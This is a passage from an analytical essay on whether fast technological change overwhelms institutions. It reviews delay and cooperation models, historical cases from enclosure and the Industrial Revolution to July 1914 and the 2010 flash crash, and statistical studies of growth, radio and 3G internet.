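In the first, institutions take about four years to adjust. They adjust to what voters wanted *T* years ago, because elections are infrequent and decisions take time. In the second, voters' values move towards a target, σ(D), with a time scale of 15 years. The target falls as *D* rises, since people with plenty of democratic participation feel less need for more. The parameter β sets how sharply it falls. If *D* is 20 per cent above its balance, the target drops from 1 to about 0.54 when β is 5, and almost to zero when β is 20.

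With a four-year delay, the system settles after a disturbance if β is below about 11.4 and swings indefinitely if β is above that. At β = 20, each swing takes about 24.5 years. Recovery is very slow even well below the threshold, taking about three decades at β = 7.5.

Gros converts β into a time scale for public opinion. In a version of the model that spreads the delays over a range of years, he finds that politics becomes unstable once opinion shifts on a time scale shorter than 15 months if the average delay is four years, or shorter than seven months if it is one year. These thresholds depend heavily on how he models the delay, and with a single fixed delay of four years, the same conversion gives a threshold of more than two and a half years. The instability consists of regular swings within a democracy, and Gros says the model does not describe a change to another form of government.

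The conversion also confuses the speed of voters' reactions with their strength. Opinion "accelerates" in this model because voters react more strongly to the same disturbance. Gros raises β and leaves the 15-year time scale of values unchanged, so the headline result is partly about the strength of the reaction. The shower example has the same ambiguity, since the user gets into trouble by turning the tap far, even at an ordinary speed. Speed does matter in the equations, because shortening the 15 years would also bring the instability closer. But if voters react mildly enough, the system is stable however long the delay.

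The evidence for the model is slight. Gros assumes that institutions need four years to adapt. He mentions Australian polls with swings similar in length and size to the model's, but says that a proper test would need much more data. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) measures an acceleration in the turnover of popular music. It suggests that politics may have sped up in the same way, but that is a large inference to draw from music data.

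### When copied knowledge goes out of date

Institutions rely largely on copied knowledge. Judges follow precedents, doctors follow guidelines, and young journalists learn from older ones which sources to trust. Copying saves people from working everything out alone, as long as the world still resembles the one in which the knowledge was first learned.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled this trade-off. Some people work out the right behaviour for the present environment, which takes effort. Others copy someone from the previous generation, which takes no effort but may give them an answer that is wrong or out of date.

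In a simple version of the model, suppose working things out uses up 30 per cent of the benefit of being right, and the environment has a 5 per cent chance of changing in each generation. The two strategies then do equally well when about 88 per cent of people copy, and the copiers are right 70 per cent of the time. If the chance of change rises to 20 per cent and people go on copying as before, the copiers will eventually be right only 33 per cent of the time. More frequent change is enough to make the copied knowledge less valuable, even if each new environment is no stranger than the last.

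If people adjust, the share who copy falls to about 42 per cent and copiers are right 70 per cent of the time again. Once the chance of change reaches 30 per cent, copying is no longer worthwhile at all. A court in that position would have to reason through most cases from first principles, which takes longer than following precedent.

This model predicts less damage than the others. After people adjust, the average person is exactly as well off as before, because copying spreads until its advantage is gone and so had never made the population better off. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed in later models that copying can benefit everyone if people work out the easy problems for themselves and copy only on the hard ones. Such a population has more to lose when the environment changes faster, because tradition becomes less useful.

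### Cooperation when the rules keep changing

Institutions also need people to cooperate when they could gain by cheating. A company may tell a regulator about a fault because it expects fair treatment next time. That expectation depends on the two dealing with each other again under similar conditions.

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. In a single round, a player always does better by cheating, but in a long series the loss of trust can outweigh the gain. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Suppose also that a payoff in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever is then worth 30, while cheating now is worth 14, with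 5 from this round and 9 from all the later rounds in which both players cheat.

Now suppose that in each round there is some chance that new technology replaces the game with a different one, in which nobody's past conduct counts. This makes future trust less valuable. If the chance is 20 per cent, continued cooperation in the present game is worth 10.7 and cheating 7.6. At 50 per cent, cooperation is worth 5.5 and cheating 5.8, so a sensible player cheats. Cheating becomes the better choice above about 44 per cent, though this threshold depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative.

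Cooperation fails here because the game changes too often, even if every new game is as good as the old one. Still, each change has to be large or strange enough to wipe out trust. If the company and the regulator can foresee the new game, they can agree to carry their reputations into it. Such an agreement is easier when a technology develops along familiar lines, as with ever cheaper shipping, than when it changes society in unexpected ways. The damage is also reversible in principle, because the players can start to build trust again when the games stop changing.

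The result is a problem for the defence of rapid innovation in Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel, an American writer with libertarian views, favours "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over "stasis", in which authorities plan and control the future. Her dynamic society still needs rules. People need commitments that are understandable, enduring and enforceable, and they build their own competing sets of more specific rules on top of them. But if technology changes the situation before people can learn and test these rules, the commitments don't endure, and dynamism would work only below a certain rate of change.

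A defender of Postrel could reply that many small groups writing their own rules will adapt faster than one central authority. In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a dynamic society would then have a higher *a*. This argument is plausible for rules that affect only the people who agree to them, but less convincing where an innovation harms people who have no part in the agreement.

### Applying the models to real institutions

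These models prove that speed alone can cause failure in systems with certain properties, but not that courts, legislatures or newspapers have those properties.

Nobody has measured *a* for a legislature or a court. To say that *r* exceeds *a*, a researcher would have to measure technological and institutional change on the same scale, and also find out how large a gap the institution can tolerate. In the growing town, both are counted in school places. For a court, the number of cases might work. It is hard to think of a similar unit for a legislature that faces AI, and Ogburn had much the same problem when he tried to measure cultural lag.

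*Below the Surface* (2026) describes a possible starting point, a method by Schweitzer and colleagues (2022) that uses records over time to measure how well a social organisation resists shocks and how well it can reorganise. The measure of reorganisation is conceptually similar to an adaptation rate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack general statistical methods for estimating the parameters of such models and testing them against other explanations. They nevertheless list Brexit, financial crises and AI governance among their examples of rate-induced tipping, without fitting the model to any of them. They also say that AI develops faster than regulators can adapt "by many orders of magnitude", but they measure neither speed. This is a common weakness in the field. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) notes that critics accuse researchers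 of using the term "tipping point" too freely for social systems.

The models also leave out institutions' ability to redesign themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues keep *a* fixed in the single-system model for simplicity, and in the network it changes only with the health of the neighbours. But a legislature can set up a specialist agency, delegate decisions, or take a whole class of disputes away from the courts, as American states did with workmen's compensation. If a growing gap prompts such reforms, *a* rises and the institution survives speeds at which it would fail in the model. Pressure can also lower *a*. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* describes "rigidity traps", in which a tightly connected system resists change even when it needs to change, and so loses its capacity to adapt.

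The model also treats the environment as beyond the institution's influence. That is reasonable for a coral reef in a warming sea, but legislatures can tax, license or delay a technology, and courts can stop a company from selling it. A working institution therefore has some control over *r* as well as *a*, and it may lose that control as its performance declines.

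## Historical cases of fast technological change

In sixteenth-century England, landlords could often earn more from sheep than from grain. They fenced off open fields and common land, turned ploughland into pasture and evicted families who had farmed it. For about 150 years the Crown tried to restrain them. The economic historian Karl Polanyi believed that the Crown slowed the change just enough to save the country. His account is a classic argument that the speed of change matters in itself.

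If Polanyi was right, a government can do in practice what the models only suggest, and slow a change until people can keep up with it. But nobody can rerun English history at a different speed, so his claim needs careful checking. Four questions help with this case and with later ones:

- What changed, and how fast?
- Which institution came under strain?
- Did the technology work as intended?
- Would the same change have done the same harm if it had come slowly?

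The answer to the last question is always partly a guess.

### Enclosure and the Crown

Enclosure achieved what the landlords wanted. According to *The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944), enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the growing wool industry later led to the cotton industry. But enclosure also strained village custom, which had given poor families their homes and a share in the common land, and the courts that were supposed to punish illegal enclosure.

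Polanyi accepted that enclosure was economic progress. In his view, the harm depended on whether evicted families could find other work, such as spinning and weaving, before they were ruined. That depended on how fast landlords evicted people compared with how fast new work appeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues make much the same comparison in their model, between the speed of change and the adaptation rate.

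Nineteenth-century historians dismissed the Crown's laws against enclosure as useless because they didn't stop it. Polanyi replied that slowing a change is an achievement even if the change still happens, since its rate is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself".

But Polanyi also concedes that the laws against enclosure never seriously obstructed it. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field of grass. Laws that people evaded so easily can't have slowed enclosure much. Polanyi could answer that the Crown also acted through its own councils and courts, but he does not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without them.

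Later research makes it less clear whether the Crown slowed enclosure. The historian J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that about 45 per cent of England was already enclosed by 1500. Landlords enclosed only another 2 per cent or so in the sixteenth century, then 24 per cent in the seventeenth, when the Crown lost its power to resist. This pattern could mean that the Crown had held enclosure back effectively, or that landlords had little left to gain from it in the sixteenth century and more to gain later.

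Polanyi himself says the devastation happened "only in patches". A slower change would probably have done less harm to a village in one of those patches, because older tenants could have stayed on while their children looked for other work. But losing the common land would have hurt the poor at any speed.

### The Industrial Revolution

Polanyi thought that England suffered a similar catastrophe about 150 years later, when it industrialised and no government slowed the change. The machines again worked as intended. But for the country as a whole, the change was surprisingly slow. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) describes a gradual acceleration rather than a "take-off". Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830 and by about 0.8 per cent a year by 1860, according to Crafts's figures as reproduced by ITIF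 (2020), an American think tank. *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* reports that economic historians settled on this gradual view about two decades ago.

At first, workers gained little from the growth. The economic historian Robert Allen calls these decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent (Allen, quoted in Conversable Economist, *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause*, 2019). Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) reports that the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the century.

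Other economists attribute the pause to causes other than fast technological change. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes it to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. Measured against the price of the goods that workers made, wages rose about as fast as productivity. Workers still gained little, because the things they bought became more expensive relative to the things they made. In an earlier version of the paper, Crafts (2020) wrote that economists who want a historical example of rapid labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere".

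But national averages hide the much faster change that officials and workers faced in some towns and trades. Bradford, a wool town in Yorkshire, grew from about 13,000 people in 1801 to 104,000 in 1851. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton trade fell from roughly 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Parliament and the town governments took decades to respond. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. An act of 1802 limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills but left enforcement to local volunteers. Parliament created paid factory inspectors in 1833, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. It passed the first national Public Health Act in 1848, after one cholera epidemic and as another approached, but left most towns free to ignore it. Parliament made the main duties compulsory in 1875.

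Slower growth would have helped Bradford with its drains and the town that ran short of school places. But many town governments also lacked the legal power to build sewers, and ratepayers resisted paying for them. Children's long hours had even less to do with the speed of growth, because a mill owner could work a child for thirteen hours a day until somebody stopped him, however quickly he had opened his mill.

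The timing also counts against speed as the main cause. Productivity grew about twice as fast around 1860 as it had before 1830, yet by then wages were rising and the laws were improving. Parliament probably adapted faster than it had in 1800, because it now had inspectors' reports and national statistics on deaths. If so, the ability to learn made more difference than the doubling of productivity growth.

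Social Europe's *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* credits labour laws, education and social insurance with spreading the gains to workers. The dates only partly support this. Real wages were growing from 1840, according to Allen (2021) in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, but Britain did not make schooling compulsory until 1880 or introduce national insurance until 1911. Those two reforms may have helped later, but they cannot have ended the earlier pause in wage growth.

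Polanyi himself explains the Industrial Revolution mostly by the creation of a market economy rather than by the speed of change. He calls the market economy the "one basic change" because it turned land and labour into things for sale, and he says that creating it gradually "in no way affects the startling nature of the changes involved". Mayhew's *Markets to Market to Protection* summarises what Polanyi called the "double movement". Parliament deliberately extended the market, for example by reforming poor relief in 1834 and repealing the tariffs on grain in 1846, while workers, landowners and even bankers sought protection from it. Much of what Polanyi objected to was therefore the policy of a working institution, and a slower version of the same policy would have had the same result.

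### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the early 1450s, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had a press. His workshop's earliest products included indulgences, certificates that the Catholic Church issued in return for donations. About sixty years later, printing presses spread Martin Luther's attack on indulgences. The first 4,000 copies of his appeal to the German nobility, published in August 1520, sold out within weeks.

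The Church's way of settling disputes about doctrine could not match this. Pope Leo X excommunicated Luther in January 1521, more than three years after the dispute began, and the general council meant to answer the Protestants did not meet until 1545, at Trent. Catholic writers also made much less use of the press. The historian Mark Edwards counted about five German-language printings of Luther's works between 1518 and 1544 for every one by all his Catholic opponents together. Some of these opponents had access to the same presses but held back because they thought it wrong to argue about doctrine in front of ordinary people.

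Printing helped the Reformation. The economist Jared Rubin found in *Printing and Protestants* (2014) that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. But because the study compares cities with and without presses, it provides little evidence on whether there would have been less conflict if presses had spread more slowly.

There are reasons to doubt that rapid change brought by the printing press caused Europe's religious wars. The press had been in use for two generations before Luther, so the Church had time to get used to it. Religious war also did not require printing. After a church council burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415, his followers fought a series of wars from 1419 to 1434, before Europe had printing presses. The wars that followed the Reformation began in 1546 in Germany and 1562 in France, long after pamphlets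 first spread widely, when kings and princes had armies and territory at stake.

Scholars adapted to print better than the Church did. Overwhelmed by the number of new books, they developed indexes, bibliographies and new ways of taking notes. Long, in *An Ancient Problem*, treats this as part of a pattern in which each new medium causes anxiety and people then adapt. This account fits scholarship, but it leaves out the people who died in the wars. Print built institutions as well as straining them. *Everything happens so much* says that the newspapers of the French Revolution shaped a new political public, and cites Benedict Anderson's argument that printing made modern nations possible.

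### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. For more than three weeks little happened in public. On 23 July, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. It declared war by telegram on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany gave Russia twelve hours to reverse the order. By 4 August, Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

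Diplomacy was the institution under strain. Ambassadors and foreign ministers had a few days to handle a crisis among several governments, while telegrams crossed one another and answers arrived after the decisions they were meant to influence. Stephen Kern, a historian who studied changing ideas of time in this period, argued in *The Culture of Time and Space* (1983) that electronic communication had left leaders without time to reflect. A. J. P. Taylor had put more weight on the railways in *War by Time-Table* (1969). On 1 August, when the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might stay neutral, he asked his chief of staff to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. (After the war, the general in charge of the railway section wrote a book to show that he could have done it.)

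Some historians do not accept that speed was decisive. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders were willing to risk a general war in pursuit of their aims. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg concluded that the politicians understood what mobilisation meant and remained in control, and that the generals' plans had not forced their decisions. Austria-Hungary also chose the 48-hour deadline itself, rather than having it imposed by the telegraph. It did so after weeks of preparation, and wrote demands that it expected Serbia to reject.

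The telegraph had also been in use during earlier crises that ended peacefully. In the winter of 1912 to 1913, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops near their shared border for months and then stood down. Even in July 1914, the telegraph once helped delay the war. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, though he ordered it again the next day.

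Like the railways, the telegraph was too old for July 1914 to count as a case of rapid technological change. Governments had been using it for about sixty years.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American stock trading changed quickly between 2005 and 2009. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates it, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79 per cent in January 2005 to 25 per cent in October 2009. Rival electronic markets took the rest. Over the same period, the average time to complete a small order on the exchange fell from about ten seconds to 0.7 seconds. Rules and supervisors that had suited one large exchange now had to cover many linked markets, where programs traded faster than anyone could watch.

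On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the firm told the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

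An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, buyers returned. Some individual shares still changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. By three o'clock most prices had recovered, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices.

The selling program did exactly what its user had told it to do. However, a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of completing them. Prosecutors said he was doing this on the day of the crash, but the program's behavior did not depend on any dishonesty.

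The investigation also found that the firm had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. Comparing the two sales comes closer to isolating the effect of speed than most historical cases do. The firm took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in the earlier sale, and about twenty minutes on 6 May. But the sales also differed in other ways. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt on the day of the crash, and the earlier sale had combined human traders with programs that took account of price and time.

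They isolate the speed of the sale, though, rather than the speed at which automated trading had spread. If programs had taken thirty years to replace human traders, regulators would probably have seen smaller accidents first and added safeguards, but this is speculation. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. The new rules had problems too. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts left traders unable to price many investment funds. But the SEC learned from the crash and kept its capacity to act, so the case supports only the mild claim that rules arrive late.

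### Fast change without breakdown

Anyone who picks cases because something went wrong will find that fast change accompanies trouble. The decades after the Second World War are a useful check. Angus Maddison, who reconstructed economic growth for most of the world, estimated the following annual growth in output per person:

| | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Europe | 0.8% | 4.1% |
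| United States | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 0.9% | 8.1% |

In Western Europe and Japan, democracy collapsed in many countries during the slow period and grew stronger during the fast one. During the fast period, tractors, cars, television and antibiotics changed daily life while governments built welfare states. The share of Japanese workers in farming fell from about half in 1950 to less than a fifth in 1970.

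The boom is also awkward for Polanyi because he thought that protective intervention by the state would end up destabilising a market economy. The Conversation's *The Great Transformation by Karl Polanyi is a classic critique of capitalism* (2024) points out that heavily regulated economies grew for more than twenty years without this happening. His defenders can reply that the regulation made such rapid change bearable, which is why he recommended it.

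South Korea changed even faster. The share of its people living in towns rose from 28 per cent in 1960 to 74 per cent in 1990, whereas in England and Wales it rose from about a third to just over half during the first half of the nineteenth century. South Korea's schools and economic ministries became much stronger, but its courts and legislature fared worse for a long time, since the army seized power in 1961 and killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. Free presidential elections returned in 1987, after 25 years of very rapid growth.

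Japan also failed to respond promptly to industrial pollution. Doctors reported a mysterious nerve disease in the fishing town of Minamata in 1956, but the government did not officially acknowledge until 1968 that mercury from a chemical factory had caused it. In 1970, parliament passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session.

Both countries were catching up, which probably made the speed easier to handle. Their officials could see what cars and steelworks had done in America and Europe, and could copy the rules as well as the machines. Institutions may be able to keep up with very fast change if officials know where it is heading. The growth figures also measure output, and a country can double its output of familiar goods without bringing new kinds of cases to its courts.

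Fast growth did not protect Iran. Its economy grew by close to 10 per cent a year from the early 1960s to the mid-1970s, and its monarchy fell to a revolution in 1979. (In 1968, the political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued that rapid modernisation destabilises countries with weak political institutions, a theory that researchers have since tested statistically.)

Russia's reforms in the 1990s are another warning, although they changed policy, not technology. In a foreword to Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argues that reformers created a market before the government had built the laws and institutions it needed. The economy shrank by almost half, and the poverty rate rose from 2 per cent to nearly 50. Stiglitz blames both the speed of the reforms and how they were carried out. But Poland freed most of its prices almost overnight in January 1990, and its economy was growing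 again by 1992.

### Have institutions lost the ability to absorb shocks?

Perhaps institutions could once keep up with new technology but have since lost the ability, as Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They reason that destroying things is easier than building them, so people find the harmful uses of a new technology first. In their view, each technology therefore causes a shock, and laws, treaties and social norms then absorb it and steer the technology towards better uses.

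Gabe and Shimi's main example is nuclear technology. It began with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but in the eighty years since, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. Nuclear power stations also cause fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. Gabe and Shimi believe society has become worse at handling new technology over the last few decades, partly because technology has accelerated and partly because institutions have weakened and become rigid.

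Only the first of those causes concerns the speed of technology. A legislature so rigid that it can hardly pass a law will fail to handle even slow technological change. Gabe and Shimi do not measure how much each cause contributes, and their examples of recent failure do not clearly depend on speed. Junk food, for instance, makes people ill because of what is in it, and people who ate it would still have gained weight if it had spread over a century instead of a few decades.

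Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example of institutions absorbing a technological shock than they seem. People at the time did not feel that institutions were keeping up. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann warned that technology was advancing much faster than systems of government. Gingrich 360's *Too Many Things Going Wrong* applies his warning to a recent run of computer failures. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* recalls that the strategist Herman Kahn calculated that a nuclear war might kill as many as 160 million Americans. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

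Institutions helped prevent nuclear war, but so did luck and the nature of the weapon. A nuclear bomb requires scarce material and large factories, so a treaty that binds a few dozen governments can greatly reduce the danger. Fear of retaliation would also have restrained those governments even without a treaty. The same institutions might have failed at the time to control a technology that anyone could copy.

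Institutions also failed to cope with many older shocks. American firms began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, and by the following year workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning. The government did not start to phase it out until the 1970s. American accident law took about as long to adapt to machinery. Some later responses were faster. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, thirteen years after two chemists identified the danger, and the SEC responded within weeks of the crash of 2010. These examples are no more systematic than Gabe and Shimi's, but they cast doubt on the simple claim that institutions used to cope with such shocks and no longer can.

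A fair test would choose technologies by date, before looking at how each one turned out. Researchers would then record when each technology's harm became clear and when an effective rule arrived. If the delay between the two had grown over time, institutions would have become slower. If the delay had stayed the same while harm arrived sooner, faster technology would be the better explanation.

### How people choose their cases

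The optimistic reading of history has the same selection problem. *Technological progress isn't always good* (Yglesias 2026) objects that people who expect new technology to turn out well are mostly thinking of the past 250 years, and of disputes within particular societies. For the Inca, ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster with no later recovery, because the newcomers destroyed their whole society. Even in this case, the effect of speed is hard to separate from other causes. A more gradual arrival might have given the Inca time to learn about guns and to recover between epidemics, but they would still have faced conquerors and diseases that were new to them.

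Few people write about fast technological changes that caused little disruption, and leaving out these cases makes speed look more dangerous than it is. For example, the share of American homes with a television rose from 9 per cent in 1950 to 87 per cent in 1960. Critics have blamed television for shallow politics, but courts and legislatures continued to work, and it rarely appears on lists of technologies that overwhelmed institutions.

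Detailed case studies often show how a failure happened. Investigators of the 2010 flash crash could follow individual orders through the market and see how rising volume made the selling program speed up. Historians can order the telegrams of July 1914 by the hour. Such evidence can show that haste contributed to an event, but it rarely shows what would have happened without it.

Rapid change also tends to coincide with other causes of conflict. In 1914 it coincided with an arms race and rival alliances, and in the sixteenth century with a dispute about salvation. In England, the people who set the pace of enclosure were often those who profited from it. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* reads Polanyi as describing a political struggle over the pace of change, in which each group tries to get the state on its side. Fast enclosure was therefore usually also a victory of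 landlords over tenants, and the tenants would have resented losing even if it had happened slowly.

Comparing places hit by the same shock can remove some of these difficulties. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the shortage of workers pushed wages up. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger, while lords in Western Europe did not, and feudalism weakened. The shock was about equally sudden in both regions, so its speed cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Earlier differences in their institutions, which Acemoglu and Robinson describe as small, are a better explanation.

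## Statistical studies of new media, automation and rapid growth

Statistical studies avoid picking cases by including every country or region with usable records, then test whether the places that changed faster did worse. The earliest studies looked at schooling and economic growth across whole countries. Later ones each look at a single technology, such as radio, mobile internet or industrial robots.

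### Schooling, growth and political disorder

Between 1945 and the early 1960s, the share of South Koreans who could read rose from less than 20 per cent to more than 60 per cent. By one estimate, law schools in 1960 produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Student protests brought down the government that year.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, Huntington (1968) saw South Korea as one example of a general danger, that people's demands on a government can grow faster than its institutions. People learn of a better life from schools, newspapers and cities, he argued, and they demand it from the government. Strong parties, courts and ministries can bring these people into politics and meet some of their demands. If these institutions develop too slowly, the result is riots, coups and revolts. The idea resembles Ogburn's cultural lag, but the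 lag Huntington described can bring down a government.

He summarised the argument in three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation is his term for the spread of schooling, literacy, mass media and city life. Mobility opportunities are chances to get ahead without politics, for instance by finding a better job. If mobilisation doubles and nothing else changes, instability doubles too, but if institutions also become twice as strong in the same period, instability does not change. Nobody can measure these quantities in common units, so the ratios express the theory but can't be used for calculation. They also contain amounts rather than speeds, though speed matters in the theory because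 schools and radio stations spread quickly, while a strong political party takes a long time to build.

Huntington separated the level of modernisation from its rate, and concluded that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability". Across 66 countries, revolutions were much rarer where a larger share of children attended primary school (a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But across 70 countries, instability was higher where enrolment was *rising* faster (0.61). It was also higher in countries that were modernising faster, by a combined measure covering 67 countries (0.65).

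But a country with 95 per cent of its children in school can add only five percentage points, so enrolment rose fastest mostly in countries where it had started low. Those countries were also poorer, and many had only recently become independent, so their institutions would have been weak however fast enrolment rose. Huntington notes that most social indicators rise faster where they are low. A fairer test would compare countries that started with similar enrolment. Much of his evidence on rates of change also comes from one unpublished master's thesis from 1965.

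Later history is also a problem for Huntington's theory. In a foreword to the 2006 edition, Francis Fukuyama points out that political disorder was far more common between 1945 and 1968 than between 1968 and 2006. Yet much of East Asia modernised extremely fast in the second period. Perhaps the new states' institutions had matured by then, which would fit Huntington's theory. But that would also fit a theory in which young institutions are fragile and the speed of change hardly matters.

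In *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the common view that growth leads to political stability. He argued that growth can make a country richer while making most of its people poorer. Suppose ten people earn 100 each, and a new factory doubles the income of three of them and cuts the income of the other seven by a tenth. Total income rises by 23 per cent, but seven of the ten people have a grievance. The three winners may also cause trouble if they want political power to match their money. Growth also draws people into cities, away from the families and villages that used to support them. Speed matters in this argument because if the factory's effects took forty years to arrive, most of the losers would retire before they lost anything.

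Even the data in Huntington's book did not support Olson. Across 53 countries in the 1950s, those with faster growth tended to have less internal violence (a correlation of −0.43). Among the poorer countries, the relationship was negligible. Huntington concluded that schooling and the media were the destabilising part of modernisation, and that growth mattered mostly because it lagged behind them.

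Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, ran a better test. They classified every government in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as a democracy or a dictatorship, and counted how often democracies fell. They then divided the years by how rich the country was and whether its economy had grown in the year before, which allows a comparison of different rates at roughly the same level. The following chances of a democracy falling in a given year come from their counts:

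| Income per person (1985 dollars) | After flat or falling income | After growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Growth was safer for democracies than decline in every row. Very fast growth did not look dangerous either. Democracies fell in 1.7 per cent of the years after growth below 5 per cent (fifteen falls) and in 1.3 per cent of the years after faster growth (five falls). With so few falls, chance could easily explain the difference. Still, if fast growth were nearly as dangerous as a recession, we would expect more than five democracies to have fallen.

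Przeworski and Limongi also tested whether growth over longer periods predicted collapse better than growth in a single year, as it should if the adaptation gap builds up over years of rapid change. They found that only growth in the most recent year mattered, and that the danger came from a shrinking economy.

Later work mostly agrees. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* lists growth with moderate inflation among the conditions that help democracies survive. *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* describes Olson's thesis as an exception, with less empirical support than the view that good economic performance protects democracies.

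Epstein and colleagues, in *Democratic Transitions*, object to sorting all governments into two kinds, because many countries are "partial democracies" with only some features of a full democracy. If a country's courts lost their independence but it kept holding elections, it might never be counted as a failure. The figures are therefore good evidence against the idea that fast growth brings democracies down, but much weaker evidence about damage to their capacity. They also measure income, which can grow quickly without much new technology.

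### Radio and mobile internet

Studies of a single technology avoid that last problem, but people who buy radios or smartphones differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore look for some accident that gave one place better access than another.

In Germany around 1930, one such accident was radio reception, which depended on transmitters and terrain. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with and without radio access over several elections. While the Weimar government controlled the political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, pro-Nazi broadcasts began before the election of 5 March, and the effect of radio reversed. According to an earlier version of the paper, one month of Nazi control undid all of radio's earlier effect against the party.

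Neither the technology nor the number of people with radios can have changed much in five weeks, but radio's political effect reversed because different people controlled the broadcasts. Someone who looked only at the years before 1933 might have concluded that radio protected democracy, and would have concluded the opposite from the later years alone. Neither result depends on how quickly Germans had bought radios.

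*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), the largest study of mobile internet, combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of 3G coverage. 3G networks were the first mobile networks fast enough to make social media and video practical on a phone. On average, people's approval of their government fell as 3G coverage expanded in their region.

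The details suggest that people were learning about their governments. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government censored newspapers and television, which left people more to learn online. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval. Regions with 3G also reacted more strongly to real scandals such as the Panama Papers, the leaked files on offshore companies. People who trust their government less because they have found out it is corrupt understand it better than before, so falling trust is a poor measure of damage to shared understanding.

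In Europe, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and raised it for anti-establishment populists, but not for the rest of the opposition. This effect is harder to explain as voters simply learning about their government, because those who only wanted to punish a bad one could have chosen any opposition party.

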